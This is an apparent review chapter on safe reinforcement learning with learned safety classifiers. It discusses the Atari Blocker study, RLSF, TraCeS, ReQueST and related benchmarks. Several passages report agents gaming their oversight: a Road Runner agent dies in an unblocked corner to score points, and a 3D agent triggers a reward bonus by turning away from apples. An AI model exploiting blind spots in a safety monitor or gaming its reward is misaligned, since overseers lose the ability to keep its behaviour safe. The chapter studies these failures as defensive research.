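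Prinster and colleagues solve the selection problem by capping the density ratio. They begin with a policy known to be safe, record its actions and any real violations, and reweight these to estimate the risk at each possible cap. They start with a strict cap and loosen it as long as a cautious estimate of the risk stays within the user's tolerance. The deployed policy then rejects actions that would exceed the cap. With a cap of 3, for example, a violation that the safe policy commits on 1 per cent of visits can occur on at most 3 per cent under the deployed policy. The calibration uses observed violations instead of a classifier's predictions, so it includes violations that the classifier would miss.

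Their main examples are answering medical questions and designing molecules, and in their risk formula, situations come from the same distribution whichever policy acts. But a robot's actions determine which situations it meets next, so the changes in probability allowed at each step multiply over a run. If every action can be up to 1.1 times as likely as before, a particular 50-step run can become 117 times as likely. Keeping the ratio for the whole run below 2 would require a cap of about 1.014 per step.

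## Experiments in which people labelled the unsafe behaviour

Few researchers have trained an agent against a classifier fitted to human labels and then counted the true violations. The 2017 Atari study by Saunders and colleagues is still the most informative case, because one of its classifiers held up against every agent tested, while another failed against at least one.

### How the Blocker works

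Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a game without a single catastrophe, meaning an action the human overseer would not accept even at the start of training. Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an outcome in each game to treat as one. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, the bird must not lose a life on the first level. The overseer could prevent any of these by changing the agent's action at the last moment, and so needed no skill at the games.

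The procedure had three stages:

1. For 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer sent a safe one to the game instead and gave the agent a penalty in place of its reward.
2. The researchers paused the game and trained a convolutional neural network, a standard type of network for images, to predict which actions the overseer had blocked. They called this classifier the Blocker, and set its threshold so as to avoid false negatives.
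3. The Blocker took over from the overseer for 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed.

The penalty works like a learned cost with a fixed multiplier, whereas the veto has no counterpart in a CMDP. With either method, a false negative lets the unsafe action go ahead and the agent keeps any reward from it.

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders.

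The researchers also trained agents with the penalty but no veto. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, yet the catastrophes never stopped completely. To find out why, the researchers counted how often a Pong agent under the Blocker still proposed catastrophic actions. It did so 0.012 times per episode in normal training and 0.003 times once they froze its learning. When they also made it always choose its most probable action, it stopped completely. The agent was apparently forgetting what it had learned, which is the problem that the intrinsic fear method addresses. In a CMDP, too, no veto blocks the agent's actions, so it may keep committing violations even if its cost classifier detects all of them. We therefore can't conclude from a count of violations alone that the classifier is at fault.

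### The exploit in Road Runner

In Road Runner, an agent can score more points by letting the bird die at the right moment. It then repeats part of the first level, where it earns more than on the second level, which takes a long time to learn. Researchers already knew that agents discover this trick, and Saunders and colleagues hoped that the Blocker would prevent it.

With the first Blocker, deaths were rare for most of training. After about 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the Blocker still prevented the usual kind of death, but the agent had found another way to die. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote.

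The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000-frame training set and retrained the Blocker.

| Oversight | Deaths per frame | Deaths per million frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| First Blocker | 0.002 | 2,000 |
| Blocker retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 | 100 |

The rate for the first Blocker averages over the long quiet period too, so it understates how often the agent died after it found the corner.

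The death rate had also spiked a few times before that point. Saunders and colleagues used reward to distinguish these spikes from the exploit. Reward fell as deaths rose during the early spikes, so the Blocker's errors weren't benefiting the agent, whereas dying in the corner earned points. Anyone who can measure true violations can make the same comparison, but it only shows a correlation. For example, a delivery robot that gets faster may earn more reward and also meet more pedestrians, without exploiting any errors. Removing the points for the repeated part of the level and checking whether the agent abandons the corner would be a stronger test. The researchers don't report doing this, but they knew how dying could earn points, and the agent was waiting for the coyote, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

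The reason the Blocker missed these deaths is much less clear. Saunders and colleagues write only that the position "presumably fooled" the network because it looked different from other positions. That would make it a case of missing coverage, one of the three origins of blind spots described earlier. But the twentyfold improvement after label correction suggests that wrong labels were the cause. Both may have contributed. If very few training frames showed the top of the screen, a couple of wrong labels there could have been enough to make the Blocker miss the deaths. Saunders and colleagues don't report whether any of the corrected frames came from that area.

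Retraining a network may also give it different blind spots, even if the labels stay the same, and an agent may take a long time to find them. In preliminary experiments, agents had found other ways past an even earlier Blocker. To measure the effect of the corrections, the researchers would have had to retrain several Blockers on the old labels and several on the corrected ones, then compare the two groups.

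The rule for replacing blocked actions could also have contributed. In Pong the Blocker always substituted "up", and in Space Invaders it removed "fire" from the agent's action. In Road Runner it made the agent choose again, but it never blocked the action with the lowest score, so the agent always had a move available. If every move in the corner scored above the threshold, the one with the lowest score would still have been allowed. The flaw would then be in the veto, because the classifier would have had no false negative there. The study doesn't give the Blocker's scores in the corner, which would show whether this happened.

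The researchers found labelling mistakes by reviewing episodes and by looking for frames where the Blocker's prediction differed from the label. Comparing predictions with labels is quick, but it finds only mistakes that the Blocker has not learned to reproduce. If an overseer makes the same mistake every time in one part of the screen, the Blocker will probably learn it, and its predictions will then match the wrong labels.

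### Why the Pong classifier held

The Pong Blocker learned from one agent's play. Saunders and colleagues then used it to oversee agents with different network designs, an agent trained with a different algorithm, and one that had previously earned points for entering the forbidden zone. It blocked every attempt to enter the zone, and all the agents still mastered the game.

One reason is that the rule is simple. Whether an action is catastrophic depends on the paddle's height and direction. In the slides *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, Evans, one of the researchers, plots the Blocker's output against the paddle's distance from the zone. The overseer had always intervened before the distance fell below 20, so the training data contained nothing closer. The Blocker still blocked every "down" action below 20, though its scores fell as the paddle got closer. It also needlessly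 blocked most "up" actions there.

The falling scores suggest that the Blocker might eventually have failed further in. But it didn't have to work there, because the paddle must first pass through the band just above 20, where the overseer had supplied examples of exactly the move to block. Road Runner has no such border, since the coyote can catch the bird in many places.

The agents also had little to gain from a false negative by the Pong Blocker, because they could master the game without entering the zone. In Space Invaders, a player could shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it, but the agent did not seem to use this strategy, and blocking it did not lower its score. In Road Runner, the catastrophes were more varied and also earned the agent more points, so comparing the games can't show which difference mattered more.

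The agent that sought out catastrophes doesn't resolve this, because it had learned to enter the zone in a modified game before the Blocker was used. The opponents in the humanoid experiment described earlier trained against the network they defeated. A closer test would reward a Pong agent for entering the zone while the Blocker was running, without penalizing blocked attempts. If the Blocker kept preventing catastrophes for as long as the Road Runner agent needed to find its corner, the simple rule would be the better explanation.

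The conference abstract that Saunders and colleagues published in 2018 covers only Pong and Space Invaders, so it gives a much more favourable picture of the method than the full paper does.

### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time with a short formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person must watch for each catastrophic one. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations. Multiplying them gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

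The ratio was this low only because a new agent keeps trying to enter the zone. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already behaved this well, the same 120 examples would have taken

$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9.6 \text{ million seconds},$$

or about 110 days without a break. At eight hours a day, that is 333 working days to teach a network one height on a screen. A team that begins with a careful base policy, as a company testing robots among pedestrians should, is in this expensive position from the start. Agents that learn faster can make it worse, because they stop producing examples sooner.

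The overseer's interventions can also make examples scarce. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. Once the overseer had stopped it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties, and for many episodes it never went near the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples for all three would have taken 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right, which they could do because they knew where the missing examples were.

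The formula also leaves out catastrophes that the agent has not yet discovered. The Road Runner agent found its corner after about 16 million frames. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would have had to watch for 148 days. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that a complete handover to the Blocker may be impossible in many domains for this reason. Either someone watches throughout, or the system detects new situations and calls the person back. The 2017 study adds that such a detector must have no false negatives. The detector would have had to recognise the corner of the screen as new, although the Blocker had apparently seen nothing wrong with it.

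### Labels from a model-based agent

The amount of human work also depends on which agent produces the examples. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, used an agent that learns a model to predict the next state and reward, then plans by testing random action sequences in that model. A person blocked unsafe actions through a web interface for up to 1,000 steps before a classifier took over. After 200 episodes, the system used the planner's successful runs to give a model-free agent, which learns by trial and error without a predictive model, its initial training, then trained it for another 1,000 episodes.

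One of the two test problems was Island Navigation, a small grid on which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into the water. The table compares classifiers trained on data from the two kinds of agent. Recall is the share of unsafe actions that a classifier flags, so its false-negative rate is 100 per cent minus its recall. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are unsafe.

| Labelled steps | Recall, model-based | Recall, model-free | Precision, model-based | Precision, model-free |
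|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 98% | 69% | 53% |
| 750 | 92% | 100% | 80% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 96% | 81% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% |

Prakash and colleagues say that the model-based classifier had higher recall on average, but their figures show 98 per cent for it and 98.5 per cent for the other classifier. Recall didn't improve steadily with more labels, which suggests that the differences between these recall figures are mostly noise. The model-based classifier's advantage was its higher precision, which meant that it interfered less with safe actions.

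The researchers then counted catastrophes during training, using classifiers with 1,000 labelled steps:

| Agent | GridWorld, no classifier | GridWorld, with classifier | Island Navigation, no classifier | Island Navigation, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 162 | 54 | 188 | 157 |
| Model-based, then model-free | 49 | 7 | 100 | 22 |

The 157 catastrophes are compatible with a recall of 96 per cent. A blocked agent can try again, and at a miss rate of 4 per cent, that many catastrophes would take about 3,900 attempts, or roughly three per episode. But even in this tiny grid world, the 22 catastrophes occurred with a classifier that had perfect recall on held-out human labels. The held-out examples must have been too few, or too unlike what the agent met later. Nothing in the task rewards stepping into the water, so the catastrophes probably resulted from chance errors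 and unfamiliar states rather than exploitation.

### Labelling behaviour before it happens

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced ReQueST, which asks people to judge hypothetical behaviour, whereas the methods above ask them to judge what an agent actually does. ReQueST learns a simulator from earlier data, generates runs in it, and trains a reward model on the user's judgments of those runs. It then uses the improved model to choose the next runs to show, including some to which the model gives a very high reward. If the user says that such a run is unsafe, the method has found an error in the reward model before any real agent could exploit it. For a cost classifier, the equivalent would be to show people runs with high reward and low predicted cost.

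That study simulated its users with a program that supplied the judgments in a simple two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game. ReQueST's reward models transferred better than those of earlier methods to environments with different starting states.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues repeated the method with real people. Their agent sees a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge counts as unsafe.

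Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arenas to provide data for the simulator, with instructions to avoid danger. Contractors spent another 10 hours judging imagined runs. While watching a clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 curves were for random behaviour. For the other 200, the researchers used gradients to find action sequences with the highest or lowest predicted reward.

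This is a reward model, but it treats danger almost as a yes-or-no cost. Contractors had to draw the lowest possible value as soon as the agent got too close to the edge, even if an apple was nearby, with no values between that and zero. The evidence on recognising danger should therefore carry over fairly well to cost classifiers, though there was no separate cost limit. Rahtz and colleagues say that a learned constraint would make an "invaluable comparison", but they did not run one.

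The finished agent ate two apples on average. The method had 3 to 20 times fewer violations in all of training than a standard algorithm, and all of the method's violations were mistakes contractors made while exploring. The standard agent learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times first. When the researchers removed every unsafe run from the simulator's training data and collected new curves, their agent's safety did not change significantly.

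The agent exploited a hand-written rule rather than the contractors' judgments of danger. Because the curves rewarded being close to an apple, the best strategy would have been to stand next to one forever. The researchers therefore added a rule that gave a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. The fall was supposed to indicate that the agent had eaten the apple. Sometimes the agent instead walked up to an apple, turned sharply away so that the apple left its view, then looked back and repeated the process. This could trigger the bonus even if the reward model was right about every frame.

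The agent's planner compared only 128 random action sequences at a time, each with some turns followed by straight movement. If such a limited search can find an exploit, the agent's good safety record may partly reflect how weakly the planner optimised against the reward model. A policy trained against that model for millions of steps would test it more severely.

Rahtz and colleagues also found that the reward model's error on held-out curves was a relatively poor guide to how well the agent performed. They explain that the labelled clips did not necessarily cover the states the agent later visited, and that contractors found it hard to judge distances consistently in blurry images. The researchers therefore chose the model's settings by running agents in the arena itself, which they acknowledge isn't an option outside a simulation. Choosing a cost classifier's settings this way would require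 letting agents have accidents and counting them.

Rahtz and colleagues also tried simpler labels, marking each moment as good, unsafe or neutral. Agents trained on these labels barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the model had very few examples to learn from. It would also lack examples of unsafe events that rarely occur in random behaviour. The method also benefits from states that are nearly unsafe, such as standing close to an edge. The researchers contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where there are almost no states between the cup being safe and being broken.

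*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) presents DROPJ, a method meant to reduce the computation needed for ReQueST's repeated rounds of queries. A person drives a racing car in the learned simulator for a few minutes, deliberately driving unsafely some of the time. The person then compares pairs of clips from this driving and can say that safety was the reason for a choice. With typical weights, an ordinary preference counts as 0.75 and one based on safety as 1, so the reward model separates the clips more strongly when one of them is unsafe. In tests with real users, producing clips this way greatly reduced computation. Giving safety as a reason could make the deployed car safer, but sometimes worsened its performance.

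The shortcut has a drawback that these results don't measure. ReQueST searches for runs that its current model overrates, whereas a person controlling the agent produces the mistakes that people think of, and few people would have thought of sending Road Runner to the top right-hand corner.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) comes closer to the CMDP setting. It learns a cost for each step from labels that accept or reject a whole run, then trains a policy under a constraint on that cost. Most of the labels come from a script. In a small study with human labels, the agent received no task reward. This tests whether an agent can learn to be safe from such labels, but the agent had no incentive to exploit false negatives because doing so would earn it no reward.

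## Simulation benchmarks in which the true cost is known

Road Runner records every lost life, so Saunders and colleagues could count the deaths that their Blocker missed. Simulation benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning allow the same check in every task, because the simulator calculates the true cost at each step. The agent does not see this cost, but a script converts it into the kind of labels a person might give. After the usual training loop, researchers can compare predicted violations with true ones.

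If an agent's total predicted cost is within the limit but its total true cost is above it, the classifier has missed violations. The true cost alone is less informative, because an agent can exceed the limit even with a perfect classifier. Low and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on the true cost in twelve tasks with a limit of 25, and its average cost was above 25 in five of them. Most of the studies below report only the true cost.

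The script also removes labelling mistakes. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses the benchmark's own cost function as its labeller so that such mistakes can't confound the test of the algorithm. But a script never reacts late or repeatedly overlooks the same hazard, as a person might, so these benchmarks don't test wrong labels, one of the three origins of blind spots described earlier. The hidden costs are also simple, such as a speed limit or a line that the agent must not cross. Results from these benchmarks therefore probably overestimate how well the methods would work with labels from people judging whether a robot is "too close".

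### Learning from labelled segments

Chirra and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), alternates between collecting labels and training the policy. It assumes that costs are 0 or 1 and that the cost limit is known. The labeller sees a whole episode, then marks each segment unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. A segment can be a single step or the entire episode.

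Let $p(s,a)$ be the estimated probability that a step is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its probability of being safe is the product of the steps' probabilities. Fitting this product directly fails for long segments. Even if every step in a 500-step episode has a 99 per cent chance of being safe, the product is only 0.7 per cent, and in a test by Chirra and colleagues the training gradients either exploded or vanished. They therefore use a surrogate loss that gives each step the label of its segment:

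$$L=-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\sum_t\log p(s_t,a_t)+(1-y)\sum_t\log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a safe segment and 0 for an unsafe one. This loss is never smaller than the original, so reducing it also limits how large the original can be.

Many of the resulting step labels are wrong because safe steps in unsafe segments are labelled unsafe. Unsafe steps are never mislabelled, since any segment that contains one is unsafe. Let $d_g$ and $d_b$ be how often a step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. The loss is lowest when $p$ equals $d_g/(d_g+d_b)$, the share of the step's occurrences that are in safe segments, and the classifier flags the step if this share is below one half. Suppose the delivery robot's labelled segments include a crowded crossing and the empty pavement just before it. The crossing occurs only in unsafe segments, so $p$ is 0 and the classifier flags it. If 60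 of the 100 segments that contain the pavement go on to the crossing, $p$ is 0.4 for the pavement, and the classifier flags it too, although it is safe. Shorter segments reduce this error, and labelling each step separately removes it.

The classifier therefore has false positives but no false negatives. For any policy, the predicted cost exceeds the true cost by the discounted time the policy spends in safe steps that the classifier wrongly flags. This difference can't be negative, so a policy within the limit on predicted cost is also within the limit on true cost.

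The corollary requires every state and action to occur in the labelled data. If the robot has never driven behind the glass bus shelter, $d_g$ and $d_b$ are both 0 there and the formula for $p$ is undefined. In practice a neural network extrapolates from other places. A similar condition keeps the density ratios in the earlier error bounds finite. The corollary also assumes correct labels and a classifier that reaches the exact minimum of the loss in every state. Together these assumptions exclude all three origins of a blind spot, so the corollary isn't evidence that blind spots are rare.

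Random labelling mistakes would not weaken this argument much. With labels on single steps, the classifier still flags an unsafe step as long as most of its labels are "unsafe", so labellers could miss it 40 per cent of the time. If reflections in the glass make them miss it 60 per cent of the time, the classifier will classify it as safe, however many labels they provide.

### Asking about new states

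RLSF is designed to satisfy the coverage condition by sending a run to the labeller if it contains enough new states. It converts each state into a short binary code, which similar states usually share, and treats a state as new if its code has never occurred in a labelled run. The labeller receives fewer runs as the agent encounters fewer new states.

Saunders and colleagues wanted a detector of this kind to call the overseer back after the Blocker took over. The counts have an advantage here because they don't depend on the classifier's confidence, which may be high in a blind spot. Chirra and colleagues found that their classifier was less accurate on new runs than on familiar ones, which is an assumption behind the method. With a similar number of queries, choosing new runs also worked better than choosing random runs or the runs on which the classifier was least certain.

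The method judges whether a state is new by its code, which records only the signs of random weighted sums of the sensor readings, so doubling every reading leaves the code unchanged. A dangerous state that shares a code with a labelled safe one would not trigger a query. The method also doesn't check for the errors that a fragile classifier can make in familiar states.

### What RLSF achieved

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF mainly in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In the Circle tasks, a robot earns reward by driving around a circle but must stay between two lines that cut off the circle's sides. In Blocked Swimmer, a three-segment robot earns reward by swimming to the right but must not pass a certain point. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot must stay under a speed limit.

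The two comparison methods, SIM and SDM, steer the policy towards runs labelled good and away from those labelled bad, without fitting a cost classifier. SIM counts a run as good only if it is safe and well rewarded, while SDM judges safety alone and adds the reward separately. The table gives the percentage of steps that were unsafe under a cost limit of zero. The figures for the learned methods are averages over six training runs, and those for the true cost come from the best run.

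| Task | RLSF | SIM | SDM | True cost | Return, RLSF | Return, true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 1.9 | 35.2 | 11.4 | 0.4 | 36.4 | 45.3 |
| Car Circle | 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Blocked Swimmer | 0.01 | 13.3 | 92.8 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 22.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.06 | 0 | 59.4 | 0.4 | 2,113 | 2,787 |

RLSF did this with far fewer labelled runs than the other two methods, which received a label for every run. SIM had a perfect safety record on HalfCheetah, but its return was only 257, so the agent was safe because it hardly ran.

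Blocked Swimmer is the most relevant task for exploitation. SDM's agent spent nearly all its time beyond the forbidden point and earned a reward of 87.0, almost four times as much as the agent trained on the true cost. Violations therefore greatly increased reward, yet RLSF's agent almost never committed them. But the swimmer, like the paddle in Pong, can reach the forbidden area only across one border, where labels are easy to collect.

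The 1.9 per cent for Point Circle amounts to nine or ten unsafe steps in each 500-step episode. *ILCL* (2025), which tests learned constraints in new environments, uses a stricter measure, counting an episode as a violation if a single step breaks the true constraint. An agent that is unsafe on 1.9 per cent of steps could fail every episode by that measure. If RLSF's agent had reached zero predicted cost, by the corollary it would have had no violations. Some violations may come from incomplete policy training, since even the best agent given the true cost was unsafe on 0.4 per cent of steps.

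Because a script provides the labels, it is also easy to overlook how much work they would take a person. Point Circle needed about 890 labels, one for each episode. In Point Goal, where a robot drives to a target and avoids obstacles, contacts with obstacles are so brief that whole-episode labels made the classifier much too cautious. The script therefore labelled every step of about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps each. At the 0.8 seconds per observation that Saunders and colleagues measured, a person would need 73 days without a break to label those steps.

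In Car Circle, Chirra and colleagues added a constant to the cost limit to offset the excess caution caused by the classifier's false positives, and larger constants gave better performance. The corollary still holds only if the constant is no larger than the overestimate, and nobody can calculate the overestimate without knowing the true cost.

### Labels on whole runs

TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, doesn't need to be given the cost limit. A script labels a run safe if its total true cost stays within a hidden budget of 25. The model estimates the probability that a run is safe so far and updates it after every step. If a step lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, its factor is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The product of all the factors is the probability that the whole run is safe, and the negative logarithm of each factor serves as the cost of its step.

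The learned cost depends on what has already happened in the run. Hitting an obstacle when the agent has used 3 units of its budget barely changes the probability that the run is unsafe, while the same collision at 25 units makes it unsafe. Low and colleagues found that the learned cost usually peaked just after the true total passed 25. The model therefore passes a compact summary of the run so far to the policy and the cost critic. A person labelling a single frame couldn't check this cost, because the frame doesn't show how much of the budget is left.

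The agent must keep the expected total of these costs at or below $-\log 0.9$, about 0.105. Without discounting, this would ensure that the average predicted probability of a run being safe is at least 90 per cent. But the method discounts the costs, which loosens the constraint most for those late in a run, when runs often exceed their budgets.

Low and colleagues trained the model to about 95 per cent accuracy on existing data before policy training, then kept retraining it on new runs. They compared TraCeS with RLSF and a simpler model that learns a cost for each step and a budget from the same kind of labels. The table gives the average true cost over eight training runs. The cost limit was 25.

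| Task | True cost | RLSF | Simpler model | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle 1 | 21.5 | 1.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| Car Circle 1 | 23.5 | 33.8 | 28.2 | 11.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.1 | 0.5 | 99.7 | 22.4 |
| Hopper | 29.1 | 20.4 | 284.2 | 17.1 |

TraCeS stayed under 25 on average in all twelve tasks, while the simpler model exceeded 25 in seven. The simpler model had reached about 95 per cent accuracy beforehand, which again suggests that accuracy on existing data is a poor guide to the resulting policy's safety. Its Hopper results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 289.

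RLSF's result in Car Circle 1 is harder to explain. The cost RLSF predicts should be an upper bound on the true cost, yet the true cost averaged 33.8, with a standard deviation of 41.7. In some runs, the classifier may have missed unsafe states, or the policy's predicted cost may also have exceeded the limit. The predicted costs would show which happened, but Low and colleagues report only the true costs.

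*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) also converts one label per run into a cost for each step, but works entirely from logged data. Each label records whether a safety monitor halted the run. The agent can't generate new runs to label, so its cost model isn't corrected while the policy is learning.

### What new labels correct

RLSF and TraCeS both update their classifiers during policy training, which affects which errors last. If a classifier misses a violation that raises reward, the agent commits it more often, so the labeller sees it and the next version of the classifier can flag it. If the classifier wrongly flags a safe place, the agent stays away and no new labels arrive to correct the mistake. Chirra and colleagues suggest this is why their agents became too cautious when the team kept only the labels from about the last two rounds of data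 collection.

A frozen classifier keeps its false negatives as well as its false positives. On the Goal task, Li and colleagues found that their frozen cost model led to more violations than their updated one and a slightly higher return (24.79 against 23.41). Exploitation would produce this combination of more reward and more violations. However, the returns varied between training runs by more than this difference, and an agent trained on the true cost also went slightly over the limit of 20, settling at 20.70. The experiment is too small to show that the frozen model's agent was exploiting errors.

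Their method also uses new labels to check whether the model underestimates cost. For each batch of new runs, it compares the share the model predicts to be unsafe with the share labelled unsafe. If the labelled share is higher, it adjusts the training loss so that the model predicts higher costs for unsafe runs. This check isn't possible with a frozen model, because no new runs are labelled.

Relabelling can correct an error only after the agent has committed the violation. This does no harm in a simulator, but the delivery company would learn about the gap behind the bus shelter from people its robot had already brushed past.

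### Training a new agent on a frozen reward

A policy trained alongside a model that keeps being updated can perform well even if the final model is poor, because the policy may depend on corrections the model received during training. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this for rewards in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained an agent together with a reward model that learned from comparisons between clips of the agent's behaviour. A script made the comparisons, with random mistakes that were more likely when two clips had similar rewards. The researchers then froze the reward model, trained a new agent on it from scratch and measured the new agent's true reward.

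In HalfCheetah without a speed limit, the researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons. Its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, always with 2,000 comparisons spread over 50 rounds. For each setting, they repeated the reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each frozen reward. When the sampler trained longer, it performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

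Their explanation is that a well-trained sampler produces mostly clips of good running. A sampler given 8 million steps trained for 160,000 steps between rounds, compared with 20,000 at the lowest setting, so the comparisons contained few examples of the transition from bad running to good. This did not hurt the sampler, which had already made that transition. But a new agent starts with random movements, and the frozen reward guided it poorly at that stage.

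The second experiment shows more directly how missing data can mislead an agent. The environment is a 20-by-20 grid with a wall across the middle and a gap two cells wide. The agent should stay in the inside room. The samplers did, and they rarely visited the outside room, so the comparisons put few constraints on the learned reward there. The network predicted more reward in some outside cells than anywhere inside. About half of the new agents did worse than their samplers, many with a return near zero, while the others did better.

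Averaging five reward networks solved the problem in this environment. Each network trained on a different random resample of the comparisons, so their errors in the outside room partly cancelled out. Roughly, if the errors in 200 outside cells were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest error would average about 2.7 for one network and about 1.2 for the mean of five. With the ensemble, every new agent did at least as well as its sampler. The sampler's own performance barely changed, so evaluating only the sampler would have missed the benefit.

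The reversal did not occur in a smaller grid of 10 by 10 cells. New agents there didn't get worse when the sampler trained for longer, although by one measure the learned reward moved further from the true one. McKinney and colleagues caution that their true rewards were simple and that the remedies may not work at larger scales.

Whether an ensemble of cost classifiers helps depends on how often each one misses a hazard, how their outputs are combined, and whether they miss the same hazards. Suppose each of five classifiers has a 30 per cent chance of missing a particular hazard, independently of the others. A majority vote misses it 16 per cent of the time. If each has a 70 per cent chance of missing it, the vote does worse than a single classifier and misses it 84 per cent of the time. Flagging a state whenever any of the five flags it reduces these figures to 0.2 and 17 per cent, but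 produces more false positives. Classifiers trained on the same labels often miss the same hazards, and then neither rule helps much.

### Why a frozen cost transferred

Chirra and colleagues also froze a learned model and trained a new agent on it, and the outcome was much better. They used the cost classifier learned with Point, a simple robot, to train Doggo, a four-legged robot that is harder to control. The classifier used only readings about the task, such as the distance to a boundary, and none about the robot's own body. The figures are averages over three training runs.

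| Task | Measure | With true cost | With frozen cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doggo Circle | Unsafe steps | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Doggo Circle | Return | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| Doggo Goal | Total cost (limit 40) | 40.86 | 37.31 |
| Doggo Goal | Return | 1.45 | 1.20 |

A learned cost can't be more informative than the true cost that produced its labels, so the lower violation rate in Circle more likely comes from false positives. That classifier was trained on whole-episode labels, which make it overcautious. The lower return fits this explanation. In Goal, the differences are within the uncertainty of three runs.

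The results contrast with those of McKinney and colleagues partly because their reward model had to guide a new agent from random movement to fast running. Doggo received the true reward from the simulator, and the learned cost only had to mark where not to go.

A learned reward can wrongly rate an unfamiliar state above every good one, and that error alone will make the agent seek it out. A cost classifier's output can't go below 0, so a false negative makes an unsafe state look no better than an ordinary safe one. The agent goes there only if the true reward is higher, as it was behind the bus shelter. We should therefore expect a frozen cost to have fewer harmful errors than a frozen reward, but those in states with higher reward can be just as harmful.

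The labelled data also differed. RLSF collected labels from the start of Point's training, when the agent still drove badly, and specifically selected new states for labelling. The worst reward models in HalfCheetah were trained mostly on good behaviour. A team that labels only the runs of a careful base policy would have data closer to the HalfCheetah case.

Finally, Doggo may have been too weak to find any errors. Its return in Goal was only 1.45 even with the true cost, whereas the best Point agent earned 26.16. A robot that makes so little progress explores few ways of gaining reward from a violation. The transfer shows that a learned cost can work on another robot, but it is a poor test of whether a capable agent would exploit that cost's errors. Freezing Point's classifier and training a new Point agent on it would have been closer to McKinney and colleagues' experiment.

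### Penalties and limits in a new task

Another advantage of a CMDP cost over a fixed penalty is that the Lagrange multiplier can adapt to a new reward. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a learned penalty may fail to prevent a behaviour in a new environment, while a learned constraint continues to forbid it.

Suppose the delivery robot may push through the bus queue on at most 2 per cent of visits. Pushing through earns a reward of 1 and waiting earns 0.2. If the fixed penalty for pushing through is below 0.8, the best policy always pushes through, and if it is above 0.8, the best policy never does. At exactly 0.8 both actions are equally good, so no fixed penalty reliably produces 2 per cent. If an urgent delivery raises the reward for pushing through to 1.5, a penalty of 0.8 no longer deters the robot. A Lagrange multiplier would rise to 1.3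 and restore the limit, but only for violations that the classifier flags.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove the general version of this. In some constrained problems, every optimal policy has to choose actions at random, whereas an agent that only maximises a reward always has an optimal policy that doesn't. They also prove that sometimes no single penalty can explain the behaviour of two experts with different rewards, even if those rewards are known.

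### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

Constraints inferred from safe demonstrations face a similar test when someone reuses them. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) learned a constraint from demonstrations by Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that was not allowed to walk more than 3 units backwards. They then used it to train a Point robot, which earned reward for circling the origin, and an Ant with two disabled legs. For Point, they relearned the constraint from Ant's position alone, the only reading the two robots share.

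Agents trained with this constraint performed as well as experts. Two simpler ways of learning the constraint, a plain classifier and a variant of a well-known imitation method, led to zero violations after the transfer but very low rewards. These rewards were lower than those of an agent trained with no constraint, even though the test ended an episode at the first violation. The learned constraints had apparently forbidden so much that the robots couldn't do their tasks, so violation counts need to be read together with rewards.

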